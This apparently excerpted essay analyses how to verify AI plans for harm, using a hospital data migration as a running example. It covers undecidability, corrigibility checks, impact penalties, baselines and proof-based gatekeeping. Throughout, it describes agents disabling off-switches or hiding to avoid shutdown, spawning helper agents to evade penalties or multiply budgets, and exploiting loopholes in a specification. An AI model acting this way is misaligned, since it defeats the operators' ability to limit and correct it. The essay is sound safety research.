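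Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting the class of programs. They argue that a machine useful against epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. I think this is a better objection to restricting the planner than to restricting its plans. The hospital can let the planner be any program, as long as it submits a list of permitted actions and something else carries them out. But a fixed list can't respond to events the planner didn't foresee, so the planner will need new approval whenever something unexpected happens.

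Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that when a rule forbids one specified operation, a checker can confirm any violation by running the script until the operation occurs, but no checker can confirm compliance for every script that complies. One of his examples is a script that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. That script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

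A time limit makes the question answerable. If the hospital stops every script after an hour, a checker can run the script in an isolated copy of the system for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be right about every script and always be much faster than running the script for the full hour, because a script can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. He built such scripts against eight checkers, and the only one that judged them correctly simulated them for the whole permitted time.

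Random programs were much easier to check. He drew 2.2 million, and about 1.6% of those whose behaviour he could determine were unsafe. A 128-step test caught all of the unsafe ones. This should reassure the manager only a little, because a planner that searches for ways around a limit doesn't write its scripts at random.

The hospital also has to enforce the time limit when the script runs for real. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes a set number of steps and then does whatever the original does. A slow copy of a harmful script passes any test shorter than its delay, but it never reaches the harmful part if the hospital kills it when the hour is up.

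The manager asks about one plan in one hospital, but the planner's seller may want to certify that the planner is safe in every possible hospital, which is harder. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to this difference. Exhaustive search can settle a safety claim about one fixed finite system, but no algorithm can determine, for every claim, whether it holds in all finite systems.

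### Checking up to a horizon

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating this requirement. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given program halts. Nayebi's own summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes this as a simple reduction that might be folklore. After proving the general result, he looks for a case that people can check.

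His positive result is a claim that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the agent has zero chance of misbehaving within a fixed horizon of H steps. He assumes that the checker has a complete encoding of the agent and the environment and can simulate them together. He also assumes that a program can recognise misbehaviour in a simulated run, and that H grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the encoding and the privacy settings. For the hospital, the encoded environment would be the manager's world model.

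The algorithm simulates many runs, scores each one 1 if the agent misbehaved and 0 if it didn't, and adds random noise to protect the privacy of the agent's owner. It declares the agent safe if the average score is below 1/4.

I don't think this test can establish what Nayebi claims. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten has an expected score of 0.1, so it will usually pass even though its chance of misbehaving is not zero. More simulations make it more likely to pass. A fast test that avoids this problem also looks unlikely. An agent could assign random true-or-false values to the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they satisfy it. A checker could then tell whether the agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero only by deciding whether the formula has any solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can always do that. The manager can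 still use sampling to detect frequent violations, or search every branch up to the horizon, which is exact but may take far too long.

Nayebi advises verifying short horizons repeatedly, which works only if each check looks far enough ahead. With the rented transfer servers, a check that looks only two hours ahead passes when spending stands at $198,400, because spending can reach at most $199,200 in that time. But shutting the servers down costs another $2,000, so the final bill will be at least $200,400.

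### What each action leaves alone

All these checks need a model of what each action does. Writing down what an action changes is fairly easy, but a proof about step 30 also depends on what steps 1 to 29 left unchanged. For example, the manager needs to know that the verified copies still exist. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. To prove that a person could look up a number and then make a phone call, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

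McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m facts, a model might need as many as m × n statements of this kind. If the migration uses 12 kinds of command and the manager's model contains 500 facts, the model might need up to 6,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that a command leaves a fact unchanged.

Planning programs usually avoid writing these statements by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. Any effect the modeller forgets is then left out of the model. Suppose the machine that hosts the old database also sets the clocks on the infusion pumps, but nobody wrote this down. In the model, restarting the machine has no effect on the pumps. The manager's proof with two identical hospitals is still valid in the model, but the real pumps lose their clock signal at step 12.

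She could instead assume that an action may change anything its description doesn't rule out. With this over-approximation, she would not overlook the pumps. But after the first restart, any verified copy might have disappeared, so she could never approve a deletion.

The number of statements she needs depends on the limit. For the spending limit, she needs only 12, each giving the most that one kind of command can add to the bill. The no-effect rule requires many more, because it involves every fact about the pumps and whatever they depend on. A proof that the migration will succeed could need most of the 6,000.

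The hospital's access rules can make some of these statements true, whatever the modeller forgot. But they don't help if the pumps' clock runs on a machine that the migration is allowed to change, or if the harm bypasses the permissions, as when a link is crowded or a nurse goes back to paper because the screens are slow. Pérez-Acle writes that the forbidden operation in his theorems is "a specified event, not a model of harm". A proof that the event never occurs doesn't rule out harm that comes about in some other way.

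### Plans that are safe only separately

Suppose the hospital is also replacing its phone system. The migration and the phone project will each cost at most $150,000. The manager checks each plan against the $200,000 limit and approves both, so the hospital may end up spending $300,000. Both proofs are correct, but each covers the runs of only one plan, and she wanted to limit the hospital's total spending.

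Some limits don't have this problem. If neither plan sends a message across the firewall, the two together don't either. But the deletion rule can fail even when both plans follow it. Suppose the migration confirms that a verified copy of the radiology archive exists and then deletes the original, while a storage clean-up confirms that the original is intact and then deletes the copy. If both check before either deletes anything, the hospital loses the archive. Lamport's check for interference between processes would reveal this conflict.

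For spending, she can set aside the maximum cost of each plan when she approves it. After she approves the migration, $50,000 is left, so she rejects the phone project. Her invariant is that money spent plus money set aside never exceeds $200,000. She can then check plans one at a time again, as long as every plan that spends the hospital's money goes through the same ledger.

Secrets are harder to keep track of. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Suppose the hospital splits the key to its archive into three shares, and three plans each give one share to the same contractor. No single plan reveals the key, but the contractor has it after all three. A checker can find this by comparing three runs. But Clarkson and Schneider show that a rule covering secrets with any number of shares is not k-safety for any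 k, so no fixed number of runs is enough to check it.

A single plan can cause the same trouble if it creates helpers. Suppose step 7 starts four helper agents, each with the same rules as the original, including the $200,000 limit. The five agents can spend $1 million between them without any agent breaking its limit. If helpers can create more helpers, their total spending has no maximum.

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every sub-agent, and any sub-agents it creates, to accept shutdown and leave the off-switch alone. He meets this condition by having each new agent inherit its creator's objectives. That works for a rule like "shut down when told", because a group follows it if every member does. In his summary, he suggests that the same construction could protect a budget. But if every sub-agent inherits the full budget, the total still grows with the number of sub-agents.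 To prevent this, an agent has to divide its own budget between itself and any sub-agents it creates.

Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step when it has learned its objectives slightly wrongly or plans slightly badly. The bound for T rounds is the size of these errors, times a constant that depends on the design, times

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,

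where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rounds. He stresses that the bound is linear in the errors, which is true, but it also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Unless the designer also clips the rewards, the proof needs γ to be below about 1/3. With γ = 1/4 and 40 rounds, the last factor is about 4 × 10²³, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the errors are almost unimaginably small.

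A plan can also leave something running after its last step, such as a support contract that renews every year. If the specification counts only payments made during the 40 steps, a planner that is short of money can push costs past step 40. The manager can prevent this by counting the whole commitment when the hospital signs it. A five-year contract at $12,000 a year would then use $60,000 of the limit on the first day, and she would reject any contract the hospital can't end.

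## How "irreversible" and "low impact" have been defined

The hospital's deletion rule was a substitute for a wider rule, that the migration must take no irreversible action. The manager might prefer the wider rule because it would also cover wiped disks, cancelled contracts and letters already sent, but she can't check a plan against it until someone defines "irreversible". Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions, have worked on defining it since at least 2008.

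### When later actions can undo an earlier one

In the simplest definition, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the state that came before it. An action with several possible outcomes can be reversible in two senses. It is weakly reversible if, after every possible outcome, at least one course of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if some policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, is guaranteed to lead back, assuming that an action repeated forever will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes.

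*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives every action a cost and defines an action as reversible within a budget k if returning to the original state costs at most k. For weak reversibility, k must be at least the cost of the cheapest way back from each outcome. For strong reversibility, it must be at least the cost of the most expensive course of events that the policy allows.

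Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart either works or fails because the item has sold out. The agent can undo the first outcome by removing the item and the second by searching again, so adding is reversible within a budget of 1, even in the strong sense. Undoing an order costs 3 if the item hasn't shipped, because the agent has to cancel, search and add the item to the cart again. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

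Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 but no strong budget, because the last action on the way back, adding the item to the cart, can fail any number of times. After each failure, the agent has to search and try again. The model doesn't include probabilities, so it can't measure how much this matters. If adding worked nine times out of ten, the way back from a shipped order would average 10 + 2/0.9, or about 12.2. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

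Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who would have to undo it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover that maintains an uncrewed outpost on the Moon. To repair one power unit, the rover may have to take a working module out of another that is still live, which permanently damages the connector. A crew could replace the connector, but the rover can't. The paper therefore calls an action irreversible if the robot's own reversible actions can never lead from its results back to the state before it. Handing over cargo also counts, because the cargo locks into place and the rover can't retrieve it. The rover may act on a guess when the action is reversible, since a wrong guess only wastes time, but it must verify every precondition before an irreversible action.

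Both definitions call an action irreversible only if there is no state from which the agent could take it and then get back. Many actions are reversible in some states but not in others, and a ban on irreversible actions in this sense would permit them everywhere. The hospital's delete command is one of these, because the IT team can undo it only when a copy exists. Driving forward is another. A rover can normally undo it by driving back, but in 2009, as Huang and colleagues recall, the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust and sank in, and months of commands failed to free it. The manager should ask whether the hospital can undo each step in the state where the plan uses it, not whether it can undo that kind of command in general.

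### What it takes to restore a record

Suppose step 17 deletes one patient's record. To decide whether that is irreversible, the manager needs three things that the word leaves out.

She needs to specify a repertoire, meaning the actions available for undoing the deletion, and a cost limit. The planner may have no command that restores records, while the IT team has last night's tape and a data-recovery firm might salvage some data from the old disk. Restoring from tape might take $150 of staff time. The firm might charge $15,000 and fail, so if it were the only option, the deletion would be weakly reversible within $15,000 but not strongly reversible at any cost.

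The third thing is a list of what must be restored. In a planning model, undoing an action means returning every variable to its old value, so whether an action is reversible depends on which variables the model contains. If the only variable is whether the record exists, retyping it from paper is enough. If the model includes the scans, the access log and the links from the laboratory system, last night's tape may not be enough. If it includes a clock, no action is reversible. Elapsed time matters in practice too, because a doctor may prescribe penicillin during the three hours when the allergy note is missing, and restoring the note won't take back the dose.

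A usable specification might read: "At the moment of any deletion, the IT team must be able to restore the record, with its scans and links, within an hour and for at most $200." The manager can check this with a test restore and a price list, without forecasting the rest of the migration. She also needs a limit on the total cost, because if the plan deletes 10,000 records, restoring them all at $200 each would cost $2 million.

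### A penalty for change of any kind

Such a rule doesn't help the nurses who wait for medication lists, because the lists load quickly again once the copying stops. To catch effects that nobody specified, some researchers have tried to define side effects in general and give the planner an incentive to limit them.

This is the "low impact" idea that Yudkowsky thought easier to specify than "do no harm". His reason, given in Arbital's *Low impact*, is that the badness of an effect depends on everything people value, while "have fewer side effects" might have a much simpler core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training.

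Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the machine the objective

U = u − μR.

Here u scores the task, R measures the machine's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts against success. To define R, they compare two possibilities. In X, a signal passes along a wire and turns the machine on. In ¬X, noise on the wire happens to block the signal, and the machine stays off. They then choose a very large number of variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. V_w is the list of values that these variables take in a possible world w, and

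R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

R is the largest difference that turning the machine on makes to the probability of any such list. The machine estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables.

Suppose the only variable is how long a medication list takes to load on Tuesday morning. Without the migration, the chances that it takes under a second, between a second and a minute, or longer are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the planner copies archives during the day, they become 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The differences are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.49, so R = 0.70. If finishing the migration is worth u = 1 and μ is 10, daytime copying scores 1 − 10 × 0.70 = −6, below the 0 for doing nothing. If the planner copies at night and the chances are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, then R = 0.02 and the score is 0.8.

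Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that a clever machine can't find one they left out. But with this formula, adding variables can weaken the penalty. Suppose daytime copying is certain to make the lists slow, and they are never slow without it. Suppose too that the description records which of 40 beds are occupied, and that all 2⁴⁰ patterns are equally likely. Each complete description then has a probability of either 0 or 2⁻⁴⁰, so R is 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, even though the slowdown is certain. Adding up the differences over all descriptions, instead of taking the largest, would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other ways of measuring the difference could work.

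They are more worried about μ. They consider starting with a very high value, at which the machine does nothing, and lowering it until the machine does something useful. But the useful range may be tiny or may not exist. Suppose a quick migration has u = 1 and R = 0.5, and a careful one has u = 0.6 and R = 0.4. The quick plan scores above zero only if μ is below 2, and the careful plan only if μ is below 1.5. The careful plan beats the quick one only if μ is above 4, where both score less than doing nothing. So as μ falls, the machine switches from doing nothing to the quick plan and never chooses the careful one.

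A flat limit of R ≤ 0.4 would select the careful plan. Researchers usually prefer a penalty because a limit allows no exceptions, however large the benefit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can't make an omelette because it must never do anything irreversible. A penalty lets a large enough benefit outweigh the broken eggs, but it also lets one outweigh a lost archive.

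### Keeping options open

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, the one used for comparison, the relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s (not the R of the previous formula). It is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if the agent can never reach x, and in between if reaching x would take a long time or is uncertain. Because of the max, only losses of reachability count. The agent's reward for each step is its task reward minus β times d, where β plays the same role as μ.

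Suppose the hospital has three archives, each either intact or lost, and the planner can destroy archives but not restore them. All eight states are reachable while the archives are intact. After one loss, four are no longer reachable, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. After two losses d is 0.75, and after three it is 0.875.

An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues object that it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their own measure gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, but the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. In a model like the hospital's with a hundred archives, losing the first still gives 0.5 and losing the other 99 adds slightly less than another 0.5. The measure also gives the same penalty for losing an archive of canteen menus as for losing the radiology archive.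 Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

- PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
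- SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here s is the state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. R(s, a) is the reward for the task itself, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

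Suppose the planner has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing, so SCALE is 20. Wiping the old disks would change these values to 4, 6 and 4, a penalty of 6. Renting a faster link would change them to 10, 8 and 5, a penalty of 3. If each action earns a task reward of 0.5 and λ is 2, wiping the disks scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1 and renting the link scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.2, so the planner rents the link.

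The link counts against the planner even though it only makes things easier. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Penalising both gains and losses causes another problem. An agent that finishes its task and stops can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so its penalty equals SCALE. With a task reward of 1, it then scores 1 − λ, so it will never finish if λ is above 1.

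Turner, writing as TurnTrout on his website, proposes a way to set the weight λ. The agent itself estimates the impact of some trivial act, such as making one paperclip, and treats that as one unit. The designers allow it N units in total, and the agent divides its penalties by the impact of N units. Since its task score never exceeds 1, any plan that uses more than N units scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still count the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the original method's main limitations.

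TurnTrout defines impact as a change in "our ability to achieve goals", meaning people's ability, but the formula uses the agent's ability as a stand-in. In the hospital, the two can differ. When the planner floods the link at ten in the morning, a patient gets a dose late, but the planner's own ability hardly changes because it can free the link a moment later.

### Compared with what?

Every one of these penalties needs a baseline, and researchers have mainly considered three:

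- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything up to now except its latest action.

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent any change. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. A migration planner with this baseline would have a reason to stop doctors from updating records. Under the other baselines, the customer's meal counts as something that would have happened anyway.

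The inaction baseline can lead a planner to undo the benefits of its own work, which the literature calls offsetting. Suppose a failing disk will destroy an archive, and the planner gets a reward of 5 for rescuing it. Under inaction the archive would be gone, so the planner is penalized 1 for each day the rescued copy exists. If 20 days remain, rescuing the archive and keeping it scores 5 − 20 = −15, while rescuing it and deleting it the next day scores 5 − 1 = 4. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once and would penalize the deletion as well, so the planner keeps the archive.

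On a larger scale, Arbital describes a machine that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. Under the inaction baseline, a sufficiently powerful machine might also edit its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done without it.

The stepwise baseline removes these incentives but has other problems, one of which is that it can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so comparing the two worlds then shows little harm. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can disable its off-switch now or one step later. They calculate that the penalty for disabling it now is 1 when only the next step is compared, but 1/(1 − γ) when the comparison is with actual shutdown, where γ is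 the weight on later rewards. The second penalty is 250 at γ = 0.996, the value they use in their experiments. To fix this, they simulate both worlds further ahead, with the agent doing nothing after the step in question.

A second problem is that doing nothing can be unsafe for these agents, just as halting a plan halfway can be unsafe for a monitor. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. It would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway if the agent had stopped steering. Similarly, a planner that has moved half the archives could add to the disorder with little penalty.

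The third problem is that people want some offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Similarly, a planner that opens a firewall port for the copying gets no credit for closing it afterwards.

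Lindner and colleagues want agents to undo changes they made only as a means, like the open door, and to leave alone the results that were the point of the task, like the rescued archive. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and forbidding the agent to interfere with anything downstream of the goal. This requires a graph and a task with a definite goal state, and they leave other tasks as an open problem. They also consider the simpler proposal of rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, but this gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

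### Chaos

In a busy hospital, a ten-second delay to one medication list can change which nurse is free when the next ambulance arrives, and by evening many patients are in different beds than they would otherwise have been. Under a measure that compares bed assignments, every plan therefore has a very large impact, even a plan to copy a single file.

An impact penalty can fail in two ways. If it is heavy, the planner does nothing. If it is light enough to let the planner act, every plan gets about the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which plan the planner chooses. Arbital calls this chaotic permissiveness. If moving at all will eventually rearrange the air across the planet, a powerful machine gets no extra penalty for arranging it into a hurricane that suits its goal. A weak planner may pass every test at first because its crude model predicts that most of its actions affect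 very little. As the model improves, the planner learns that everything affects everything, and the penalty stops working.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid this with their formula, R, which compares probabilities instead of particular courses of events. In their example, a machine makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and decides the election. Nobody could have predicted this, so the breakfast leaves the probabilities almost unchanged and counts as low impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) restates the measure in the notation of later work as the expected size of the largest change in any one variable. That avoids the trouble with the 40 beds, but it makes the measure sensitive to chaos again, because some variable will usually differ a lot between two worlds that merely had different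 weather.

Using probabilities also raises the question, posed on Arbital, of whether it is all right to release a poison if you don't know who will get hurt. Whether an impact measure registers the harm depends on its variables. Suppose a leak will make 100 people ill in a city of a million, and nobody can predict which. If the variables record each person's health separately, the leak raises each person's risk by only one in ten thousand. If they include the total number of people who are ill, the leak raises that total by 100, which the measure can register.

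Some predictable effects don't matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about a machine that determines its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be a far smaller effect.

### Hiding the impact in a second agent

Suppose the hospital has two migration planners, and the second will do the whole job if the first fails. The world looks almost the same whether or not the first planner acts, since the records move either way. Its R is therefore close to zero, and so is the second planner's, yet together they can flood the link, move every archive and wipe every disk. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice this problem. A planner could even create the situation by building its own backup.

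Armstrong and Levinstein also use the loophole deliberately. They imagine two machines, Alice and Bob, that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each acts as though the other is switched off. On that assumption, neither machine's output has any expected impact, because a laser with only one correct coordinate will miss. Together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if either machine can observe that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact machines could accidentally have a large combined impact. They suggest making each machine indifferent to the others, but describe this as a patch, not a proof that no other problems remain.

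The manager can close the simplest version of this gap by choosing the baseline herself. If she compares each plan with a hospital where no migration happens, the backup planner is no longer part of the comparison.

A planner that creates helpers is harder to deal with. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report that creating a second agent lets an agent escape a penalty on gaining abilities, but not one on losing them. If the migration planner would be penalized for acquiring administrator rights, it can write a helper that acquires them instead. The helper must be outside the planner's control when it begins to act, or its actions count as the planner's own. Naiff and Goel consider that condition easy to meet.

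TurnTrout describes a dilemma that he once took as strong evidence against any simple definition of impact. An agent that is penalized for effects other agents cause has a reason to stop them from acting, but an agent that isn't has a reason to get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. He proposed attainable utility as a solution, but Naiff and Goel's point about helpers suggests that the agent would still have a reason to use others this way.

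### Whether values come back in

Researchers hoped that impact penalties would work without anyone having to specify which effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues test this idea with the example of a chemical plant, where an AI system is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some of the available reactions release harmless oxygen and others release something toxic. The penalty favours the reaction with the least waste, which may be the toxic one. Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help, because a high value stops production and a lower one still penalises toxic waste and oxygen equally for the same mass.

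Arbital objects that a task can have effects people want. If a machine cures cancer, patients notice, hospitals lose income and the population grows, and nobody wants the machine to prevent any of this. Exempting whatever follows from the finished task would allow these effects, but if the machine painted cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, it would also allow the nanomachines to spread. A rule that separates the consequences people welcome from those they dread depends on the values that "low impact" was supposed to leave out.

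Arbital considers a neutral test that would limit a machine to consequences typical of its task. Most ways of painting a car cause its owner to notice, for example, and only a few cause a plague of nanomachines. But people who asked a machine to shut down a nuclear power station would want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, not aim for a typical release.

Each formula also depends on someone's judgement. Armstrong and Levinstein's needs a list of variables, relative reachability may need weights, and attainable utility needs auxiliary goals. However, Turner and colleagues report that randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to steer agents away from most of the side effects in their tests. Those tests used tiny simulated grids, and the people who built them had already decided what was worth recording, which was little except the objects at stake, such as a crate or a vase.

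These measures would also be hard for the manager to use in practice. They all compare what happens under the plan with what would happen otherwise, so she can't detect a violation from the log of a single run, just as she couldn't for the rule that the migration must not affect the pumps. She needs a world model that forecasts both. Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody can compute relative reachability exactly for anything much larger than a grid, because it involves every pair of states. A model of the hospital with 500 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

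Arbital suggests a more modest use. A task has only a few welcome side effects, so people could list those and have the planner minimise the rest. Or the planner could sort a plan's expected effects by size and ask its operators about the largest. For the migration, the manager might allow the old servers to go idle and the electricity bill to fall. If the next largest effect were "medication lists take four minutes on Tuesday", she could send the plan back. That would catch a harm that none of the hospital's three limits covers, provided the planner predicted the delay and reported it.

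## The argument over approving AI plans on harm checks alone

The manager's last idea relied on the planner to report its own side effects. Several researchers want a safeguard that doesn't depend on trusting the planner. They would let a powerful AI system act only after its plan passes a check for harm, and most of them would like that check to be a proof.

### Taking the power to act away from the planner

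Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, argues against building a single AI agent that makes its plans in private and then carries them out. He proposes that people prompt several AI models with a goal and get back many different plans. Other models criticise the plans and help people choose one. Still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the results. Under this proposal, the model that wrote the hospital's migration plan would have no account on the hospital's network.

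Drexler divides the work by role rather than by ability, so a very capable model could fill any role. The models that act as critics judge a plan's merits as well as its dangers, and he doesn't claim they will find every fault. He hopes the arrangement will make imperfect safety methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic. He concedes that someone may still build a dangerous agent, and that preventing this may take more cooperation than people can easily achieve.

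Extra critics help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten critics misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful plan gets past all ten once in 10 billion times. But if they were trained on the same data and all miss the same 1% of harmful plans, at least 1% will get through, no matter how many such critics the hospital adds.

One commenter on Drexler's essay objected that even well-behaved models would together face strong pressure to win a larger budget. Another replied that a model that deceives people leaves a record, and people will stop using it once they notice the deception. That reply addresses deceptive models, but not a system in which every model honestly argues for spending more.

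### Replacing the critics with a proof

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", proposed an open agency architecture in 2022 that relies on proof instead of critics. It works roughly like this:

1. People write a formal world model and a specification of the catastrophes to avoid. AI systems no smarter than people help them.
2. A much more capable AI system, running on an isolated computer, searches for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the specification.
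3. A small program checks the proof, and only a plan that passes leaves the isolated computer.
4. The plan runs for a fixed period and then shuts down, so people can change course.

Dalrymple hopes that a team of people can check the world model and the specification, because scientific principles and requirements are much simpler than engineering blueprints. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the plan itself. He bets that people can find a readable list of features of the future, and that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival likely. The list would cover more than "don't kill everyone" but much less than everything people value.

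Dalrymple would also cap the planner's credit for success. A planner that is scored on every increase in the probability of finishing its task can always gain by acquiring more resources, even if they only raise that probability from 98% to 98.5%. With a cap at 98%, the extra resources would not raise its score. He put the chance of the whole scheme working in time at about 30%.

In 2024 he and many co-authors generalised the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the approach's three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output, a safety specification states the property that must hold, and a verifier checks the output against both. Guarantees vary in strength. The verifier might prove that two machines never run at the same time, or only that the chance of a temperature rising above 15°C is at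 most 1%. A still weaker proof shows that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough, but not how far off the result could be if somebody stops it sooner.

Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors, also in 2024, considered a checker for cases where the correct world model is unknown. It weighs many hypotheses by the evidence for them and rejects an action if a cautious but still plausible hypothesis makes harm too likely. Suppose the manager gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that the archives and the pumps' dose tables travel over separate links, and 10% to the hypothesis that they share one. Daytime copying delays a dose with probability 0.001 if the links are separate and 0.6 if they are shared. The weighted average is about 0.06, so a checker that used the average and accepted risks below 0.1 would approve the plan. A cautious checker would use 0.6 and reject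 it. This keeps a low average from hiding a plausible risk, but it doesn't protect against a hypothesis that nobody included, and someone still has to define harm.

### What a proof does for the manager

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the planner submits a 3,000-page proof that the migration never deletes an uncopied record, the manager doesn't have to read it or trust the planner, because a small program can check every step. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls such a program a gatekeeper. The AI system can do any computation to find a solution, but it has to submit the solution with a proof that it meets the specification. Checking the proof is simple and takes little computation.

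Requiring a proof removes one of the manager's worst problems. If people reward a planner for convincing plans, it will get better at convincing them, whether or not the plans are good. A plan's persuasiveness doesn't affect a proof checker's result. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not only the ones somebody thought to test.

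Checking only for harm is also attractive because a list of prohibitions is much shorter than a full account of what people want. The hospital's list has three limits, while a description of a good migration would have to cover every department. Ammann says that advocates will often specify only which states of the world are off limits in one particular setting, and state the performance they want separately.

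But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of a British research programme's aims, acknowledges that as AI systems take over the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. A planner that can't forge a proof can still look for harmful plans that satisfy the specification.

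### Searching for what the list leaves out

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* presents this as a dilemma. A capable AI system that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find the loopholes, however long the list is. If the system obeys the spirit, the list is unnecessary, because "Don't do bad things" would work equally well. The loophole problem is the one that matters for these proposals, because a gatekeeper enforces the letter and doesn't depend on the planner's goodwill.

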